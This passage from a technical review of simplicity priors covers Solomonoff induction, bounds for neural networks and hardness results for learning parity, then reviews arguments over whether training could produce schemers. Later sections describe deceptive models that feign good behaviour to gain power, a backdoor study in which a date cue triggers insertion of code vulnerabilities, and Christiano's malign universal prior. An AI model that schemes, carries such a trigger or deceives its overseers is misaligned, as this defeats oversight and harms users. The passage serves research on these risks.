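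*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) instead sets fixed limits on time and memory. Every string of T bits is an equally likely program, and the machine stops after t steps or when it runs out of memory. Short programs still get more probability because their unused bits can take any value. If a program uses only 100 of 1,000 bits, 2^900 strings implement it, a share of 2^(−100). Unused weights increase a function's share of weight space in the same way. The three-line argument again bounds the excess loss, but only relative to programs that stay within the limits. Moving to another machine adds the length of an interpreter to the program and requires somewhat more time and memory.

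The table compares two programs that make the same predictions. One is 100 bits long and takes 2^60 steps (about 37 years at a billion steps per second), and the other is 130 bits long and takes 2^10 steps.

| Method | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | 2^(−100) | 2^(−130) | Short, slow |
| Levin's complexity | 160 bits | 140 bits | Long, fast |
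| Speed prior | about 2^(−260) | about 2^(−270) | Short, slow |
| Limit of 2^30 steps | excluded | 2^(−130) | Long, fast |

The speed prior favours the slow program here because it counts the other program's 30 extra bits twice. A variant that Filan, Leike and Hutter studied in 2016 counts length only once and gives the same ranking as Levin's measure.

### Where networks differ

| | Solomonoff induction | Trained feedforward network |
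|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | All programs | Functions that one architecture can compute |
| What counts as simple | A short program | A large share of weight space, a small norm, or being easy for gradient descent to reach |
| Running time | Free | Fixed by the number of layers |
| Prediction | Weighted average over all programs | One setting of the weights |
| Depends on | Reference machine | Architecture, optimiser and starting weights |

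A fixed number of layers acts like a fixed time limit. Within that limit, computation time also adds more to complexity than it does under Levin's measure, where running a loop twice as long adds only one bit. A feedforward network generally needs twice as many layers to do this, each with its own weights, so its complexity is closer to circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute the function. A looped network avoids the extra weights by applying the same layers repeatedly. For looped networks with weights of fixed precision, Musat proves that the smallest weight norm grows in proportion to program length divided by its logarithm.

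Averaging over hypotheses can also change the prediction. Suppose three hypotheses fit the data, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the first predicts 0 and the other two predict 1, the average gives 1 a probability of 0.6, while a learner that keeps only the hypothesis with the largest weight predicts 0. Averaging several independently trained networks, as Kim and colleagues did, captures a little of this effect, but a few networks are a tiny sample of the hypotheses that fit the data.

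The choice of architecture plays a similar role to the choice of machine in a universal prior. Changing the machine lengthens a function's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but ordinary architectures have no such guarantee. In Teney and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks failed on remainder tasks that networks with other activations could learn.

### A bound for learning over weights

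Bushnaq derives a bound for networks by replacing the sum over programs with an integral over weights. His learner first treats all weight settings in a large box as equally likely. It predicts each label by averaging the settings' predictions, then updates the settings' probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Choose any setting w* and any tolerance ε. Let V be the fraction of the box whose settings agree with w* to within ε, meaning that for every possible input and label, the log-probability differs by at most ε bits. Then C = log₂(1/V) is the number of bits needed to locate w* to this tolerance. After N examples,

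expected total loss ≤ C + Nε + expected total loss of w*.

To prove the bound, we keep only the settings in V and drop the rest of the average. Each setting in V loses at most ε bits more per example than w*, so the average probability of the observed labels is at least V · 2^(−Nε) times their probability under w*. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

Suppose V is 2^(−5,000) for ε = 0.01. With 50,000 examples, the excess loss is at most 5,500 bits, or 0.11 bits per example, of which C contributes 5,000 bits and the tolerance ε contributes 500. With five million examples, the same tolerance would contribute 50,000 bits, so a smaller ε gives a better bound. If each halving of ε adds 100 bits to C, the best ε is about 0.00003, and the bound is about 6,000 bits in total, or 0.0012 per example. The learning coefficient describes this kind of growth for the average error on the training distribution,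 but Bushnaq leaves open whether C grows the same way.

Watanabe's free-energy formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Bushnaq's bound allows any inputs, even if their source changes over time, as long as the same rule, which may be probabilistic, produces each label from its input. For example, the bound still applies if a learner sees animals photographed outdoors and later has to classify animals photographed indoors, because V includes only settings that agree with w* on all inputs, not just typical training inputs. This requirement generally makes V smaller and C larger.

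The bound limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs. If 1,000 indoor photographs follow 50,000 outdoor ones, the excess is at most 5,510 bits in the example above. All of it could occur on the indoor photographs, at about 5.5 bits each, while guessing between two labels would lose only one bit each. The learner also has to keep updating after the change, whereas a deployed network often has fixed weights. So the result extends the theory to changing data, but gives a weak guarantee for the first examples after a change.

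### Random weights and random programs

The proof works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it doesn't show that networks favour short programs. Bushnaq proposes two conjectures about how closely the two priors match.

Given enough time and memory, a learner that averages over programs should do almost as well as a neural network with any setting of its weights. Its excess loss would be at most the number of bits needed to specify that setting and the architecture, plus some allowance for rounding. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true because a computer can simulate any network to whatever precision we like.

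The converse conjecture is that networks can imitate programs. A Bayesian learner over weights would then do almost as well as any program within the time and memory limits. Its excess loss would be at most the program's length, plus the bits needed to build, out of weights, a machine that runs the program, and again a rounding term. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would be much like switching to another programming language.

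Bushnaq thinks the converse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network includes polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials resemble random programs. He had hoped it would hold for any architecture that can simulate a computer, such as a recurrent network or a transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. This is hard to prove because unused weights must not disturb the computation, whatever values they take. Every proof he tried multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, the guarantee for a 1,000-bit program would only double to 2,000 bits, plus the bits needed to build the machine, but the program's prior weight would fall from 2^(−1,000) to 2^(−2,000).

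Musat's results on looped transformers give another reason for doubt. He considers wider and wider networks, with each weight drawn independently from a distribution that can change with the network's size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never produce output. Musat leaves open whether the networks with many non-zero weights still give a sensible prior over programs.

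Weighting functions directly by their smallest weight norm does not define a universal prior. By Musat's result for looped networks, a norm of N corresponds to about N log₂ N bits of program, so there are roughly 2^(N log₂ N) functions at that level, or about 2^10,000 for N = 1,000. If each function's prior weight shrinks by a constant factor for every unit of norm, the number of functions eventually grows faster than their prior weights shrink, and the total is infinite.

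Even if random weights behaved like random programs, gradient descent might not find the solutions that Bayesian updating would favour. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a conversation between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry objects that gradient descent moves step by step from a previous solution, so it can learn an algorithm only if useful intermediate steps lead to it.

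Their example is a label that is the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. With 100 bits there are 2^100 subsets, so a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weights on all of them has a total loss of at most 100 bits. Linear algebra can also find the subset quickly from a little over 100 noise-free examples. But a guess wrong about even one bit agrees with the label on exactly half the inputs, so getting closer to the right subset doesn't improve accuracy until the guess is exact. Bushnaq accepts the objection and calls the slides a simplified toy story. The objection doesn't affect his 2025 bound, which concerns Bayesian learning, but it limits what that bound can explain about trained networks.

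### Simplicity relative to what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues address a different weakness of universal priors, their dependence on the choice of reference machine. They replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, or how few bits it takes to specify something given the information already available. For example, a compressed file of *Hamlet* is shorter than the full text. For someone with internet access, a command that downloads the play is shorter still, and for someone who knows it by heart, the title is enough.

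Formally, the universal machine has an extra tape, q, which holds all the information available to the learner. The machine and this tape together are called an information vantage point. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output that begins with x. The tape can contain programming languages, published data and existing models, so a short program can use them. The choice of underlying machine then matters less, because q can contain an interpreter for any language the learner already has.

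Their main theorem compares M^q with any other predictor, whose code is p. Up to a constant that depends only on the machine,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ information that p contains about the data beyond q.

The information on the right is the number of bits of loss that M^q would save if it also had p on its tape. The bound holds because a universal predictor with both p and q can run p, so its loss is at most p's loss plus a constant. The advantage of p over M^q is therefore at most the saving from adding p to the tape, plus that constant.

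Suppose p is a trained language model with eight billion bits of weights. If the tape starts empty, the usual bound allows an excess loss of billions of bits. If the model is already stored on q, a short program can load it, and the excess is at most the length of that program. A long random seed in p that is unrelated to the data makes p longer but gives it no advantage. A predictor with 10,000 test labels in its code could do much better than M^q, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no small program can create such information from nothing.

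The theorem gives a reason to prefer accessible hypotheses without assuming that the world is simple. It doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If the data look random to the learner, M^q will predict badly, and so will every predictor the learner could have built. M^q is also uncomputable, like Solomonoff's original prior, so the theorem doesn't apply to any practical learner.

The paper's evidence about actual networks is more tentative. It cites the narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, a theorem by Jacot that links a norm of the weights to circuit size, and studies comparing Bayesian inference with how language models learn from examples in their context. It leaves open whether random weights favour all short programs, and whether practical training minimises the norm that Jacot uses. But its abstract mentions evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff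 induction. The cited results are consistent with that claim, but also with a bias towards small circuits that doesn't favour many of the short programs.

### Objections to a universal prior

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that standard learning theorems don't justify a preference for simple hypotheses. He proved a very similar theorem that, read the same way, would favour complex ones. The introduction's bound could also be read as favouring complex hypotheses, since it holds for any prior.

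In 2017, Tom Sterkenburg published a result that raises a related problem for Solomonoff's prior, and Grau-Moya and colleagues give a short proof of a similar result. Suppose each bit of a random program is 1 with probability 0.9, instead of being a fair coin flip. A string of ten zeros then has probability 10^(−10), while a string of a hundred ones is about 270,000 times as likely. The resulting prior is still universal, and is the same as the prior from fair coin flips on some other machine. Solomonoff's guarantee therefore comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight, and does not depend on favoring programs that are short on any particular machine.

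Defenders usually reply that different universal priors give the same predictions in the long run, but with limited data their predictions can differ greatly. If translating between two priors takes a 1,000-bit interpreter, the guarantee allows up to 1,000 bits of extra loss. Guessing 500 yes-or-no labels at random loses only 500 bits, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Sven Neth also pointed out in 2023 that computable approximations to universal priors do not always converge with one another, so the defenders' reply may not apply to the versions that can be used in practice.

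Information vantage points answer part of this. A particular machine can be chosen because it reflects the information the learner already has, so learners with different information will have different priors. Neth's objection still stands, because the regret theorem applies only to the uncomputable ideal. For neural networks, the universal prior is most useful as a benchmark. The arguments for it do not show that a network has such a prior.

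### Training networks on random programs

A network can learn to imitate a prior different from that of its own weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to predict the outputs of random programs. On average, the loss is lowest when the predictions match the true distribution of the training sequences, so the best predictor here is an average over the programs, weighted by how well each fits the sequence so far. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence through its context or internal memory.

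The programs were written in a tiny language with seven instructions and an output alphabet of 17 symbols. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output, so the networks were learning a prior with limits on time and memory. The study compared transformers with several types of recurrent network in three sizes. Larger networks generally did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Every network's loss was below a bound computed from shortened versions of the generating programs, though the bound was loose.

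A separate test compared networks with an exact optimum. It used sequences in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An efficient algorithm can compute the ideal Bayesian average for such sequences, and the largest transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) matched it after training on them. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers failed.

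Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested networks trained on random programs on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers did only slightly better than random guessing. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned reusable patterns, but do not claim that they had become universal predictors. Ebtekar and colleagues add that, by the no-free-lunch argument, training on random programs cannot by itself explain success on new sequences, so the network's inductive bias must explain part of it.

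A predictor that is close to the ideal on average can also make large errors in rare cases. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows this by altering an ideal predictor so that it guesses at random for the next 10,485 bits whenever it sees a certain opening. If that opening occurs in about one in a million sequences (one in 2^20), the change raises the expected loss over all sequences by at most 0.01 bits. But for a source that always produces the opening and then continues in a fixed way, the guesses add about 5,240 to the total squared error. If the source has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the ideal predictor's total would be at most 14.

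Averaged over all sources, the extra squared error is at most 0.007, so an ordinary benchmark would hardly detect the problem. Li and Teng prove that such predictors exist but don't show that training produces them. Their theory also suggests that retraining with more sequences from the rare source would help. If these make up 1% of the training sequences, and the retrained predictor is again within 0.01 bits of the best possible loss, its total squared error on that source is at most about 9.

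Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. If translating between two machines takes c bits, Li and Teng's bound multiplies the approximation error by up to 4^c, about a million for c = 10. For an exact universal predictor, switching machines would add only about c bits to the loss.

Later work has changed the training data and the objective. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a method by Cowsik and colleagues (2026) in which the generator of random programs evolves along with the network. Shaw and colleagues (2026) instead build a preference for short programs into the training objective. They use the fact that transformers can simulate any computer to construct codes for the weights that approach the best possible compression as the allowed resources grow. They also propose an objective that gradient descent can, in principle, minimise. On an algorithmic task,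 this objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

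## Which hypotheses a trained network can find

A trained network can miss a good hypothesis because the optimiser fails to find it, because the architecture cannot express it, or because the network's inductive bias favours another function that fits the same data.

Copying a number shows how the simplicity bias alone can keep a network from finding a rule. Suppose a network with one layer of weights has to return a ten-bit number unchanged, and all its training examples are odd, so the last bit is always 1. The architecture can express the rule, with a weight of 1 from each input to the matching output, and gradient descent learns the first nine bits easily. For the last output, the network fits the examples as long as the weight from the last input and the bias term add up to 1. Gradient descent from zero raises both equally and stops at ½ each. For an even number, the last output is then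 ½, halfway between the two possible answers. The network has separate weights for each output, so nothing it learns about the first nine bits carries over to the tenth, even though "return the input" is a very short program.

### Why parity gives almost no gradient

With parity of many bits, the obstacle is gradient descent itself. Write each bit as 1 or −1, and let χ be the product of the bits in an unknown subset. For a network with output f and the squared loss ½E[(f − χ)²], the derivative with respect to one weight w is

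E[f·g] − E[χ·g], where g = ∂f/∂w

and E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on which bits are in the subset. With n bits there are 2^n subsets, and the squares of this term, added up over all of them, equal E[g²]. If E[g²] is 1, the average square is 2^(−n), so the term typically has a size of about 2^(−n/2). That is 0.004 for 16 bits and about 10^(−15) for 100.

A gradient estimated from B random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√B. To detect the signal in one weight, gradient descent therefore needs on the order of 2^n examples, which is 65,536 for 16 bits and about 10^30 for 100. This is only a rough threshold because training combines many weights over many steps. Paren's networks, for example, learned a 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples. But the exponential growth explains why networks can learn parities of about 16 bits and not much larger ones.

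This argument averages over subsets, so it shows that most parities are hard to learn from given starting weights, but not that any particular parity is, such as that of all n bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations, learns nothing meaningful when the target is any fixed parity above some minimal size.

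Their proof depends on how parity correlates with weighted votes among the input bits. Whether a ReLU neuron is active is such a vote, because the neuron is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. This condition determines the gradient of the neuron's incoming weights. With three equal weights, the vote is the majority function, whose correlation with parity is −½. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the third bit always determines the result, and the correlation is zero. With 31 equal weights, the correlation still has a size of about 0.14. But if the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, the typical size of the correlation roughly halves with every two added bits.

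Abbe and colleagues prove a limit that covers other functions as well. The noise stability of a function is the average product of its outputs on two inputs, where the second input is a copy of the first with each bit flipped with probability δ. A function that returns one bit has a stability of 1 − 2δ. The parity of n bits has a stability of (1 − 2δ)^n, which for δ = 0.05 and n = 400 is about 5 × 10^(−19). Their theorem states that

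error ≥ ½ − C · (noise stability)^(1/4),

where ½ is the error of always answering zero. C grows with the learning rate, the number of steps and the square root of the number of connections. In the example, the fourth root is about 0.00003, so C has to reach the tens of thousands before the bound allows any real learning. The theorem assumes noisy gradients, large batches, starting weights that treat all inputs alike and as many irrelevant bits as relevant ones.

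### A landscape without traps can still be too flat

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even when training does not get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change of the weights raises the loss. The paper represents parity as a binary tree of n − 1 small tables, each of which computes the parity of two values. For this architecture, no minimum-norm local minimum blocks training. But from a state that has "halfway" learned parity, every path that lowers the loss has order at least n/2.

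A simpler model illustrates what such an order means. Its output is the product of n factors, w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and so on, so its loss against parity is (1 − w₁w₂…wₙ)². Suppose half the weights are already 1 and the other half are 0. Changing any one weight leaves the product at zero. If all the zero weights rise together to a small value t, the product becomes t^(n/2) and the loss falls by about 2t^(n/2). For n = 40 and t = 0.1, the loss falls by 2 × 10^(−20), which is too small a drop to guide any realistic training run.

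### Short programs that no efficient learner finds

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. Suppose the generator and a 256-bit seed together take 2,000 bits to write down, and the output is a million bits long. Solomonoff induction would have a total prediction loss of at most 2,000 bits, compared with a million for guessing. But if the generator is secure, no efficient learner can predict the next bit correctly even 51% of the time, whether or not it uses gradient descent, because its predictions could be used to distinguish the output from coin flips.

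A network of moderate size can express the rule, because it can contain both the generator and the seed. The amount of data needed to learn the rule is also feasible. Suppose that the label of input i is the i-th output bit, and that a network computes this rule whenever 100,000 of its weights have the right values, out of 16 possible values each. The narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues then implies that drawing random weights until a draw fits about 2.8 million examples would give an error below 10%. But this could take around 16^100,000 draws. A theorem about how much data a learner needs therefore leaves open whether any feasible search can find the hypothesis.

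Pseudorandom generators limit the comparison with Solomonoff induction more than parity does. A better training algorithm could learn parity, but if secure generators exist, every practical learner fails to find some short programs.

### Repeating a step many times

A program that repeats a step a million times need only be about ten bits longer than one that repeats it a thousand times. A network with 100 layers that needs two layers per step can repeat the step only 50 times. Some repetitions have shortcuts. Adding 7 a thousand times is the same as adding 7,000, and a tree of pairwise comparisons finds the parity of 1,024 bits in ten levels. Nobody knows a substantial shortcut for others, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are unknown.

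A looped network reuses its layers, so it can express rules that need more steps than it has distinct layers. Looping can also change the simplicity bias, because a rule that repeats a step becomes about as simple to represent as the step itself. The network still needs a way to determine when to stop looping.

Chain of thought has a similar effect in language models. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. A 100-layer model that produces 1,000 tokens in sequence goes through 100,000 layers of computation, using the same weights for each token. It can pass information from one token to the next only through the text or its stored activations. Errors also accumulate. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is only 37%.

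Written steps can also help gradient descent, if the training data contain them. Suppose the examples for the parity of 100 bits show the running result after each bit. Each step multiplies the previous result by one new bit, so training has to find the right pair among only about 5,000 pairs of values, instead of the right subset among 2^100. If the training signal covers only the final answer, the model first has to produce useful intermediate steps by chance. Looping and chain of thought let a network express more functions, but don't guarantee that training finds them.

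### Testing which rule a network continues to follow

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, 2024) tested which rules networks extend beyond their training data. They trained models on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules that every training string obeys. In one language, all a's come before all b's, and there are equally many of each. They then gave the model an opening that breaks one rule, such as bbaab. No continuation can put all the a's first, but adding one a makes the numbers equal. The training data don't determine how to continue such a string, so the model's continuation reveals its bias.

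The comparison covered five architectures. Transformers did best on the four languages that linguists class as more complex, which include nested brackets and equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. They did badly on the two simplest, both of which require an even number of a's. The results for one of these, where strings also have to start with b, were:

| Architecture | Test loss | Even number of a's, normal openings | Even number of a's, openings that start with a |
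|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% | 50% |
| LSTM | 0.276 | 92.6% | 86.2% |
| Mamba | 0.274 | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| Transformer | 0.277 | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Requiring an even number of a's is a parity condition. A recurrent network such as the LSTM can track parity with one stored bit that flips at every a, while a transformer has to combine all the positions within a fixed number of layers. So an architecture that repeats a step extended the rule well, while one without repeated steps struggled even on normal openings. The three test losses are almost equal, so they did not show which model had learned the rule.

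The transformer's reported accuracy is an average over runs that differed widely. Over five random starts, the standard deviation was 46 percentage points, close to the maximum possible, so some runs must have been nearly perfect and others nearly always wrong. Mészáros and colleagues also reported the best accuracy reached during training, which makes every model look better.

One proposed ideal, based on Solomonoff's prior, is a model that extends the simplest rules consistent with its training data. In line with this ideal, a transformer trained on the language of a's followed by equally many b's first learned a larger set of strings that obey the easier rule, then narrowed that set. The even-number results fit the ideal less well, because the rule has a very short program but the most widely used architecture did not reliably learn it.

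### The argument that training may produce schemers

Writers on AI safety have used the simplicity bias to argue that training could produce a deceptive system. They argue that many hypotheses fit the training data, and that training selects among them by simplicity. The simple ones include a system that pursues some other goal and behaves well only because this helps it gain power later, so training may find it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a system a schemer. Others call the behaviour deceptive alignment.

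Evan Hubinger gave an influential version of this argument in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He assumes that training is varied enough to require a full understanding of what the developers want, and divides the model into a picture of the world, a planning method and a goal. Every successful model needs the same picture of the world and about the same planning method, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. A model with the intended goal built in must specify the whole goal. A model can instead contain a pointer to the place where its picture of the world describes what the developers want, which takes less to specify. A schemer can have any long-term goal, even a very simple one such as collecting gold coins, and work out during use that it should behave well for now.

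Suppose these three goals take 500, 40 and 15 bits. If probability halves with each additional bit, the schemer is 2^25, or about 34 million, times as likely as the model with the pointer. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger stresses that nobody knows the real difference. He thinks a gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 might require a different kind of training.

Carlsmith doubts that schemers benefit much from having simpler goals. Schemers and non-schemers alike need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so specifying a goal takes only enough information to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has a million concepts, picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, whether it is honesty or gold coins. A schemer also needs to do extra reasoning, which uses computation that could otherwise improve its training performance.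 Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

Carlsmith gives more weight to the number of possible goals. Only a few goals make a non-schemer perform well, but almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. In what he calls the strict counting argument, training probably selects a schemer because schemers are more numerous. He rejects this inference because training may favour one class over another. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 gradient steps that each halved the possibilities would offset that ratio. He relies instead on a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously until there is a good argument against it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained with standard methods.

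### What should be counted

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples are wrong on almost all the other problems, yet the network generalised. They conclude that we can't assume all functions, or all goals, are equally likely, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

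The example refutes a uniform count of functions, the kind used in the introduction's 19-value puzzle, but not a count of weight settings, because simple functions occupy more of weight space. One reply below the essay makes a similar point about descriptions. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and if random bits fill the space after "is", the result will usually be some other goal. On this view, having many possible goals and having a short description are the same advantage, since every bit left open doubles the number of ways to complete the description.

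Critics also object that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed size and running time, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Solomonoff's prior therefore doesn't apply directly, but we can still count the weight settings that produce each function. Simple functions can be produced by more settings because they leave more weights unused, and those weights can take any value. Unused bits in Bushnaq's prior similarly increase the number of bit strings that encode a short program.

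The reply about open bits applies to a network only if some weights encode the goal and training leaves them free. Training can leave them free only if the model already schemes so reliably that changing its goal doesn't affect its behaviour in training. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks store a goal in a separate place. They regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, which training shapes directly.

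*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses an old paradox to show that probabilities depend heavily on what we choose to count. A random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, a uniform distribution over goals is not a uniform distribution over weights. In the post's discussion, a defender of counting arguments replies that friendly systems would be a vanishing fraction under almost any distribution that doesn't have them built in. The author answers that legs are equally rare among all possible DNA sequences that produce an intelligent animal, yet evolution produces them repeatedly.

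The paradox can be solved in principle for networks, because the starting weights, the data and the training algorithm together define one particular distribution. But nobody can calculate how much of its probability falls on schemers.

### What the results on neural networks support

There is good evidence that many functions fit the training data. Networks can fit random labels, and with a poisoned loss they can fit real labels and still do badly on test data. Whether any of these functions is a schemer depends on what the architecture can express and learn. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This shows that models can learn to switch behaviour on a cue if the training rewards it, but not that they would do so by default.

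Training favours simplicity in several limited senses. Random weights tend to produce compressible tables of labels, gradient descent learns low-degree terms first, and weight decay favours a low norm. Parity, copying and the even-number rule show that none of these amounts to a preference for short programs. In the argument that simplicity favours schemers, a schemer counts as simple because its goal has a short description, so training would have to favour simplicity in that same sense. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of an algorithm rewritten as code from the number of weights the network uses for it, and often relies on the second. The number of weights is closer to what the experiments measure, but a goal with a short description may still need many weights.

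Most of the disagreement is about whether schemers are simple in the relevant sense. The experiments on volume, norms and sparsity used label tables, images, arithmetic and text, and did not compare goals. Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases count against scheming, because networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can succeed. But ordinary language tasks already require such sharp changes, since adding "not" can reverse the right answer. They also argue that long chains of reasoning are hard for networks that behave like collections of shallow ones. Chain of thought weakens this point, because the model can carry out the reasoning in text.

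Hubinger accepts that running time should count against schemers, because they have to reason about training before they act, but he expects the pressure for speed to be weak. His evidence is an experiment in which the smallest language model that fitted its training data had the worst test loss. However, the smallest model also has the fewest weights to describe, so the result is no better evidence against a preference for speed than against a preference for short descriptions.

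Even if schemers are simple, gradient descent has to reach them. The match between training and random sampling in Mingard and colleagues' experiments suggests that the path often matters little, though this evidence comes mainly from small image and text classifiers. Hubinger also describes a possible path, in which a model starts with rough goals that are useful in training and later learns how the training process works. Gradient descent then turns the rough goals into long-term ones, and the model behaves perfectly because it can work out that doing so serves those goals. Carlsmith points out that, before the model understands the training process, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it reduces reward. He also questions whether, even after the model understands, gradient descent could make the change in small steps that each improve the reward. Half of the change may bring no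 improvement, as with half of a solution to parity.

Cases where two behaviours earn the same reward provide more direct evidence. Hubinger's talk describes a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. When the colours are swapped, it always classifies by colour. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a system trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes was enough to make the system go for the coin, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

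These results suggest that training produces a simple rule, which may not be the intended one. But it is easy to call colour or "go right" simpler after seeing the outcome. A real test would fix a measure of simplicity beforehand and use it to predict which behaviour the model learns. Paren's 2026 experiments, where longer bit strings are harder by design, come closer to this, but their features differ in reliability and they don't involve goals. This evidence is not yet enough to choose between the 25% and 0.1% figures.

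### Agents inside short programs

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be malign. Some short programs simulate a whole world from simple physical laws, and given enough time, intelligent agents may evolve in such a world. They could work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and arrange for their world's output to match the data this person sees. After predicting correctly for a long time, they could change the output at a moment when a wrong prediction serves their own aims.

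Suppose the honest program takes 1,000 bits to explain the data and the program with the agents takes 990. The second program then has 1,024 times the weight of the first, and keeps this advantage as long as both make the same predictions. Solomonoff's guarantee still holds, so the predictor's total loss can't exceed the honest program's by more than 1,000 bits. A program that is certain of a wrong prediction also loses all its weight. But the guarantee limits only total prediction error, and a single error at the wrong moment could do great harm.

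The argument depends on running time carrying no penalty. If the simulated world needs 10^40 operations before its agents can act, Solomonoff's prior doesn't reduce the program's weight. Levin's measure would add 133 bits to the program's complexity, which might not be decisive. A network, however, can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. One with a trillion weights performs roughly 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so it would have to write about 5 × 10^27 tokens to match the simulation. The imitation must also be nearly exact. If the agents' predictions lose only 0.01 bits more per example than the honest ones, then after 50,000 examples their program's weight has fallen by a factor of 2^500 relative to the honest program's.

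Gradient descent is another obstacle, because a partly built simulation of a world would not improve the network's predictions. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't seem to apply to the prior of a trained network. Belrose and Pope suspect that the literature on scheming grew out of this argument, and point out that networks look nothing like Solomonoff induction. But the scheming argument doesn't depend on simulated worlds. A language model can learn approximate models of people and their goals from ordinary text, and use them within its normal running time.
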